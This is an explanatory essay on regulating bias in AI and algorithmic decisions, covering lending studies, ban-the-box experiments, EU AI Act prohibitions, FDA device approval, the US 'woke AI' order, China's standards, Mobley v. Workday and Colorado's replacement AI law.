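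Blattner and colleagues tried this with a simulated lender and the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The data included more than 500 variables per person.

| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 points |
| Simple model only | About 3.5 points |
| Complex model, audit of the variables that explain most of the score | 0.9 points |
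| Complex model, audit of the variables most closely linked to ethnicity | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse. These results are a strong case against requiring simple models if the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, gets a truthful description and can enforce its demands. New York's consumer department falls well short of these conditions, since it can't order an employer to change a hiring tool. A restriction is more attractive when the company's aims differ greatly from the public's, or when an audit can't detect the difference.

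Neither theory covers every reason for direct control. A legislature can openly make contested choices about values that a standards committee would make in private. A ban also applies equally to every firm and doesn't depend on an auditor the firm chose and paid. Both theories are about how to make an activity less harmful, but some people object to the activity itself.

### How removing a characteristic can widen a gap

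The most familiar ban on data forbids the use of protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. It stops a lender from deliberately charging women more, and it respects the principle that nobody should be treated worse because of how their group behaves on average. However, other data can still act as proxies for these characteristics, and the model may become less accurate for the people the ban is meant to protect.

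Suppose that among loan applicants with three years of work experience, 95% of the women and 85% of the men would repay, and the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment. A model given each applicant's sex would accept the women and reject the men. A model without this information, trained on past borrowers of whom 80% were men, predicts that 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 95% = 87% of the whole group would repay. It rejects everyone, including the women, who meet the lender's requirement.

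In simpler statistical models, the missing information also distorts the weights of other variables, an effect called *omitted variable bias*. Suppose each year of experience adds 2 points to the chance of repayment, being a woman adds 10 points, and the share of women falls by 5 percentage points with each extra year of experience. A linear model without sex then learns:

weight of experience = 2 + 10 × (−0.05) = 1.5 points per year

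The model now penalises short experience too little. This restores part of the 10 points women were missing, but it gives the same advantage to men with short experience, who haven't earned it.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, measured the effect of such laws by training models on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They simulated three legal regimes for loans other than mortgages:

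| Where | May the lender collect data on sex? | May the model use it to decide on a loan? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Canada and the EU | Yes | No |
| United States | No | No |

Without data on sex, discrimination increased nearly 2.8 times and the lender's profit fell by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article by one of the researchers. This happened more because the training procedure built and selected different variables when sex was missing than because of omitted variable bias.

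The figure of 2.8 needs some caution. It comes from a simulation with one lender's data, and it is a ratio, so a gap that grew from 0.5 to 1.4 points would produce it. It also compares precision, and another measure can give the opposite result, as in Amsterdam.

Lenders can reduce the damage without giving the model an applicant's sex. If the lender in the example trained its model on equal numbers of men and women, the expected repayment rate would rise to 90% and everyone with three years' experience would get a loan, including the men, so the lender would lose money on some of them. Lenders can also guess each applicant's sex from other variables. Kelley and colleagues' guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% while raising profit by 0.15%. They present their remedies as legally permissible, but a court might well treat using a guess about someone's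 sex as equivalent to using their sex, which is forbidden.

### Who gains when a model ignores sex and ethnicity

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform's model, which received neither borrowers' sex nor their ethnicity, set interest rates according to estimated risk. If the estimates were accurate, loans to each group should have earned about the same return. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, and those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 8.3% and 8.8%.

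The platform had therefore charged women too much for their actual risk and Black borrowers too little. To find out why, the researchers trained their own models on the platform's variables. The version without sex and ethnicity overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding the two characteristics corrected both errors but hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. The correction would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, cut Black applicants' approval rate by 3 points, and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points.

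Removing a characteristic can therefore hurt one disadvantaged group and help another. US law forbids lenders to correct for this by using sex or ethnicity to set prices, because that would be disparate treatment. The correction also has a moral drawback. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether friends and relatives can help them through a crisis. If so, a lender that considered ethnicity would charge a reliable Black borrower more because other Black borrowers had less support. But if lenders ignore sex, a reliable woman pays more than her risk justifies. The ban resolves this conflict the same way for every characteristic, regardless of who gains.

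The study is limited because the researchers had to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and addresses, the platform withheld its own risk scores, and the profit test can't show whether the platform wrongly refused loans. But the finding about women agrees with Kelley's simulation, which makes it more credible.

Both studies suggest that lawmakers should regulate the use of sensitive data for testing separately from its use in decisions. A company that is banned from collecting such data cannot check its model for bias, and this lack of data may even protect it. INSEAD Knowledge recounts that Apple Card gave a man a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although her credit record was better. New York's financial regulator found no violation, because the company had not used data on sex. Amazon removed sex and names from the CVs it used to train a hiring tool, but it could still test the results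 by sex. Before using the tool on real applicants, it found that the tool disadvantaged women. In line with this reasoning, the EU's Article 4a allows companies to use sensitive data to correct bias under strict conditions.

### The "ban the box" experiment

Some bans cover information that is linked to a protected characteristic. American employers often ask on application forms whether someone has a criminal conviction, and Black men are more likely than white men to have one. "Ban the box" laws remove the question from the form but let employers check later. Supporters hoped that more Black men would get interviews, while critics feared that employers who couldn't see applicants' records would use race to guess who had a conviction.

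Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after both places adopted such laws in 2015. They sent them in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and varied at random whether the applicant had a conviction. Many employers had never asked the question, so the law didn't affect their forms. The researchers used them as a comparison:

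effect of the law = change in the racial gap where employers removed the question − change where they had never asked it

Subtracting the second change removes any general shift in hiring between the two rounds. Before the laws, employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction than one with a conviction. White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the employers removed the question, and 43% more afterward. Black men with convictions gained a little, but those without lost more, according to Econofact's *The Effects of ‘Ban the Box’ on the Employment of Black Men*. Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated ideas of how much conviction rates differ by race.

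The experiment is strong evidence about callbacks, but it did not measure hiring, and it covered two places shortly after the law changed. Evidence on employment is weaker and more mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) found that the laws led to discrimination against minority men. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in the earlier paper's record of which laws applied where. After the corrections, the result held in one national survey but disappeared in another with a much larger sample.

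Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, found no systematic effect on the employment of less-educated men of any ethnic group. They suspect that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. But a national study of public employers found that the laws helped people with records and found no sign of racial stereotyping, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*.

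These findings can be consistent, because a Black applicant whom one employer stops calling back may find work with another that never asked about convictions, or with a public employer that follows the law more carefully. The experiment shows that hiding information can lead employers to guess at it, but not that the laws reduced Black employment overall.

An AI model without access to criminal records could make similar guesses through proxies. Unlike the employers Agan and Starr studied, it would learn from actual records, so its guesses might be less exaggerated, but they would still hurt applicants without convictions. Before banning a variable, a regulator can check for this problem by having the provider retrain the model without that variable and compare the results for each group, including people whom the variable used to help.

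### What the EU forbids

The AI Act prohibits nine practices, which the European Commission lists in full. Five of them bear most directly on unequal treatment:

| Practice | What the ban covers | What stays legal under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Scores for behaviour or personality that lead to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages | Credit scoring based on relevant financial data |
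| Crime prediction | Predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Emotion recognition | Use on workers, pupils and students | Medical and safety uses, and most other settings |
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring race, religion or sexual orientation from the body | Categories that reveal no such trait |
| Live face recognition | Police use in public places | Searches for kidnapping victims, and responses to imminent threats and serious crimes |

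The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act forbids practices, not technologies. For example, a call-centre company is not allowed to use software to judge from employees' voices whether they are angry. The ban probably doesn't cover using the same software on callers, although the Act's rules for high-risk systems would then apply.

A ban can deal with problems that a test can't. To test emotion recognition, an examiner needs to know what people felt, but the labels are often other people's guesses from a face or a voice. Software could match those guesses equally well for every ethnic group and still be wrong about people's feelings. Live face recognition poses a different problem, since a system that made no mistakes would be even better at tracking everyone who walked down a street. The benefit recipients in Amsterdam who opposed profiling itself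 raised a similar objection. A ban also covers future versions of a system, which a test of the current version doesn't.

Applying the prohibitions requires judgment about when a disadvantage is "unjustified" or a prediction rests "only" on profiling. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A police force could add one fact about a past offence to a personality profile and argue that the ban no longer applied. Such arguments may take years to reach a court, and until then the company or police force decides for itself what the ban covers.

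A fixed list can also miss new abuses, but the EU has extended its list to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

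There is little evidence yet on whether organisations comply. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026. Before then, the European Commission noted in a review of the list that member states were still choosing their authorities. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections in September, in telemarketing among other industries. To measure the effect of a ban, researchers would also need to know how many organisations used the practice before February 2025 and how many stopped. This is hard to count because firms that quietly dropped a product, or never launched it, leave little sign of it.

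### Limits on police face recognition

The EU's rule on live face recognition is closer to a permit system than a complete ban. Before using the technology, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, get permission from a judge or an independent authority, and register the system in an EU database, according to Modulos and FireTail's *Article 5 and the EU AI Act's Absolute Red Lines* (2026).

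 In an emergency they may start before registering, but FireTail notes that they must then register immediately and notify the authority.

The ban covers only live recognition. It doesn't apply when a detective compares a crime scene photograph with stored images, although wrong matches can lead police to innocent people in both cases. Some American cities go further and forbid their police to use facial recognition at all, as San Francisco did in 2019. Such a ban is easy to state, but it binds only that city's officers, who could ask a neighbouring force to run the search unless the ban also covers results from elsewhere.

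The tests of British police software suggest that a complete ban would have ended wrong matches, which affected Black people far more often than white people, but would also have deprived police of every useful lead. The stricter setting greatly reduced the bias and kept some of those leads. A ban is easier to justify if police can't be trusted to keep that setting, which British forces abandoned after a month.

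### When the human decision is also biased

When a system is banned, someone still has to make the decisions it helped with. Police without face recognition rely more on witnesses, who tend to be better at recognising faces from their own ethnic group. Employers without screening software go back to recruiters. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), an earlier version of Agan and Starr's paper, reports that white applicants received 23% more callbacks overall than similar Black applicants. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had biases.

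The effect of a ban therefore depends on what replaces the tool. The call-centre tool rejects 45% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men, a gap of 25 percentage points. If recruiters working alone rejected 50% and 25%, a ban would leave the gap unchanged and increase rejections of suitable people of both sexes. If they rejected 30% and 25%, a ban would cut the gap to five points but raise the rejection rate for suitable men by five points.

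In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) conclude that replacing human discretion with algorithms in lending reduces discrimination that comes from personal dislike of a group. But they warn that complex and opaque algorithms can make it easier to judge people by statistical generalisations about their group, sometimes unlawfully. Algorithms are easier to examine than human decisions, though. Agan and Starr had to send thousands of applications to many employers to measure human bias, while an auditor with access to a model can run as many comparisons in an afternoon.

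Recruiters differ from one another, an advantage of human decisions that comparisons with models can miss. An applicant whom one recruiter underrates may impress the next, but a widely used model can reject the same person at every employer that uses it. Even if the model were slightly less biased than the average recruiter, it could shut some people out of a whole occupation.

Lawmakers could learn more by measuring how people make decisions before banning software that makes the same decisions. For hiring, researchers could send matched applications to employers with and without the software, then repeat the test after the ban. If the stated purpose of the ban is to reduce bias, the results would show whether it had done so. They would not settle objections to surveillance or profiling, which don't depend on whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

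## Prior approval, prescribed outputs and liability for results

A ban applies to every version of a system, however well it works. Under *prior approval*, a regulator examines each system and allows its sale only if the evidence is good enough. The state can also prescribe what a system's outputs should be like, or hold companies liable for discriminatory results and let them work out how to prevent such results.

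### Approval of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Under the strictest procedure, the maker of a high-risk device has to show that it is safe and effective. Most AI devices go through an easier procedure, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market. This saves work but can carry over gaps in the evidence for the older device. If nobody checked how well that device worked for women, the maker of the new one can show equivalence without checking this either.

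Neither procedure sets a maximum gap between groups. In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA recommended that makers test devices on data that represent the intended patients and report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance doesn't bind makers, but a reviewer can ask for missing evidence. Makers can also declare that they have followed a technical standard the FDA recognises, instead of supplying their own proof of the same point. A precise standard for testing devices across patient groups would therefore fit easily into the existing system.

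Public records contain little evidence on how AI medical devices perform in different patient groups. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the FDA's summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 summaries mentioned that anyone had considered performance in demographic subgroups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found that 56% had a reported clinical performance study. Of those studies, 29% gave results by sex and 23% addressed age groups. These figures cover only what doctors and patients can find out, and makers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries include.

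Small studies are another problem. The median sample size was 300 patients among the summaries in the earlier review that gave one. Suppose 150 of 300 patients have the disease and 15 of those 150 are Black. If the device detects 90% of cases, the margin of error for Black patients is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 15), or about 15 percentage points. The maker could report a result for this group, but a reviewer could not tell a device that misses one in ten sick Black patients from one that misses one in five.

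Software also changes after approval. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker describes what it intends to change and how it will test each new version, and can then release those versions without another review. If the plan requires results for each patient group, the maker must test every update on those groups before anyone relies on it, which New York's annual audits do not ensure.

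Unlike a voluntary audit, prior approval can force a maker to provide evidence, because a maker that refuses can't sell its product. It works best when reviewers can check whether the product's answers are correct. For a device that reads scans, they can compare its answer with a biopsy or the judgement of several specialists. A regulator that approved hiring tools would first need an agreed way to judge the applicants employers reject.

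### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies their instructions as head of the White House budget office. The models must follow two principles:

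- *Truth-seeking*: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The administration's first argument for the order is accuracy. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, because its developer had trained it to prioritize diversity. People increasingly rely on such models for information, and a government has good reason not to pay for false answers. The order also doesn't restrict what private customers can buy.

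Critics reply that a government can't make a model neutral by decree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that developers can't avoid judgements when they choose data and decide how a model should respond, although they can approximate neutrality, for example by having the model present several reasonable views. Suppose a federal agency asks a model to write ten short stories about nurses. Most American nurses are women. If all ten characters are women, the model has repeated a stereotype, and if five are men, it has departed from the statistics. The agency could call either result biased, so a vendor that fears losing a contract may guess what the current administration prefers.

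In practice, the instructions require paperwork more than particular outputs. Agencies have to request the vendor's rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics, but Vought sets no minimum score. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

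The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has softened its own version. Its March 2026 draft contract clause named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and the June revision dropped the reference, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised clause makes a contractor pay for removing a model only if the agency has explained the violation in writing and the contractor has failed to correct it. It also exempts models built into common commercial products. These changes protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the agency still decides what counts as a dogma.

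Shared, open tests would make that decision easier to check. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published such a test in November 2025. The test gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides and compares how fully the model helps with each. Because the prompts are public, competitors and critics can repeat the test or object to its questions. Anthropic chose the topics and used one of its own models as a grader, so an agency would do better to have several organisations write the test together. The agency would also need more than one test, since the ranking of models by gender bias changed completely from one test to another.

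Even a perfect test of this kind would not cover most of fairness and data quality, because the order uses "bias" mainly to mean political slant. A model could treat both parties even-handedly and still reject suitable women more often than suitable men.

### China's pass rates for data and answers

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to prevent discrimination based on characteristics such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health when selecting training data and when building and running a model. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

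The national cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into numbers in February 2024, in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
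| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |

A provider must also reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The document lists 31 risks in five groups, one of which is discrimination. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has built on the document since November 2025.

These rules are far easier to check than the EU's demand for "sufficiently representative" data. A sample of 4,000 is also large enough for its purpose, since the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points if 4% of the items are unacceptable. But the method examines one item at a time, and much bias lies in the pattern across items. A collection of 1,000 accurate biographies of engineers could pass even if every engineer in it were a man.

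Like India's Fairness Score, the overall pass rate can hide a weakness. If 200 of the 1,000 test questions concern discrimination, a model that answers half of them unacceptably but makes no other mistakes still reaches 90%. A separate pass rate for each risk would reveal such a weakness.

The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But a provider has to satisfy the authorities to register, and the standard describes what they expect. Authorities can therefore use a technical standard for direct control. The same sampling procedure removes both racist texts and political criticism, and a provider can't choose to remove only the racist texts.

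### Liability without a prescribed method

Under disparate impact law, the call-centre company chooses its own methods, including its data and fairness measure, but a rejected applicant can sue over the results. Tests still matter at all three stages of such a case. At the third, for example, the applicant could present a retrained model that predicts good work equally well and rejects fewer women. A standard could help both sides by requiring the provider to keep the data and the alternative models it tried.

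The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact the lowest priority, and the EEOC then decided to close pending complaints that relied on it alone. The Justice Department went further in its June 2026 opinion and attacked the guidelines. Individuals can still sue, but without the help of an agency that has investigators and the legal power to demand records. An applicant usually doesn't know how a tool scored anyone else.

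*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of what private claimants can achieve. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued in February 2023. He says employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 positions. Workday didn't hire anyone for those employers, so the first dispute was whether the law covered it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found no support for calling Workday an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If courts keep to this reading, a provider can't avoid such claims by arguing that only its customers make decisions.

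In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley seek to represent applicants nationwide aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal bar at this stage as low. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). She dismissed a disability claim for lack of detail but let the claimants refile it. Their new complaint alleges that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment and medical leave, which often accompany cancer or asthma. In June she also allowed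 claims under California law.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and told HR Dive that its AI tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good answer to a charge of deliberate discrimination but a weak one to a charge of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage older applicants through proxies such as graduation year.

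The statistics will be hard to assemble. The case depends on whether one recommendation system disadvantages applicants over 40, but those applicants applied to many employers for many jobs. Combined figures can suggest bias where no employer treats the groups differently, as the example of two employers with very different invitation rates showed. An expert would have to compare older and younger applicants for the same jobs and then combine the results. New York's published audits would be little help because they don't have to cover age.

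Liability is also slow. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about claims and evidence, and Workday has presumably changed its software several times. The threat of a large judgment may lead other providers to test their tools sooner, but it may also lead some to avoid testing unless the law requires it, because a poor result could become evidence against them.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

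Colorado tried to combine liability with compulsory prevention. Its 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to Byte Back (2026). Companies would have had to manage the risk of discrimination and assess the impact of their systems. The Act also gave standards legal weight, because a company that found and corrected a violation could have defended itself by showing that it followed NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

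The Act never took effect. Businesses objected to its broad duties, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026, two months before the Act was due to apply, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The White House had also criticized the Act, claiming in a December 2025 executive order that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed the Act's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

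| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme and assess impacts | Yes | No |
| Tell people that a tool will help decide | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

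For bias, Colorado's change is closer to a retreat, although PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents it as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. A woman rejected by the call-centre tool will learn that a score played a part and can ask for a person to reconsider. She won't learn how much more often the tool rejects suitable women than suitable men, because even a clear letter about one decision can't show a disparity between groups, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

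The new law does strengthen liability in one respect. It confirms that both developers and deployers may be liable for discrimination under existing state law, and it requires courts to divide the fault between them. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the software firm 70% responsible, the firm owes $70,000. A contract that made the call-centre company pay the firm's share would be void. Large providers therefore have a reason to test, because they can no longer use their bargaining power to shift this risk to small customers. A developer isn't liable for uses it neither intended nor advertised. Following the law's disclosure rules is no defence against a discrimination claim.

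The law has wide exemptions. It exempts advertising, so it wouldn't cover the delivery of job advertisements on Facebook. It also exempts activities relating to fraud prevention, which might exclude a welfare screening model like Amsterdam's. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt from its main duties, which leaves questions about patient groups to prior approval. Most healthcare organisations are also exempt from those duties, except as employers. A hospital that used spending to choose patients for extra care would generally only have to give them notice that it uses advanced technologies.

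### The rules still to come

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. A first draft appeared on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and a public hearing followed on 26 October. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a company to give specific reasons and reveal any score behind them. One example is a tenant who pays a double deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100. The department's accompanying *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the subjects developers should disclose, but the draft rule on developers doesn't require bias test results.

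The sharpest dispute is over when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, since the law covers only tools that do. The October draft presumes such influence when a decision-maker has seen the output and the decision agrees with it, though a company can rebut this, for example by showing an independent review of substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That is true, but the company knows how its recruiters work and a rejected applicant doesn't. New York instead let employers decide for themselves whether their tools fell under its law, and few audits followed.

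Privacy and consumer groups still think the draft lets companies avoid responsibility, according to EPIC, a US privacy organisation. Businesses want at least another year to prepare. The attorney general has told them only that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around.

Enforcement may be light in any case. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and a company normally gets 60 days to fix a correctable violation before the attorney general takes action. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. New York's experience suggests this is far too little to find companies that never send the required notices. From January 2028, however, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies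 failed to correct a violation.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, include a conditional exemption that Colorado could have borrowed. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer. A hiring tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job is exempt if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rule prescribes no fairness measure, but an employer that wants to rely on the exemption needs evidence on both points, and so has a practical reason to test whether its tool works and whom it turns down.
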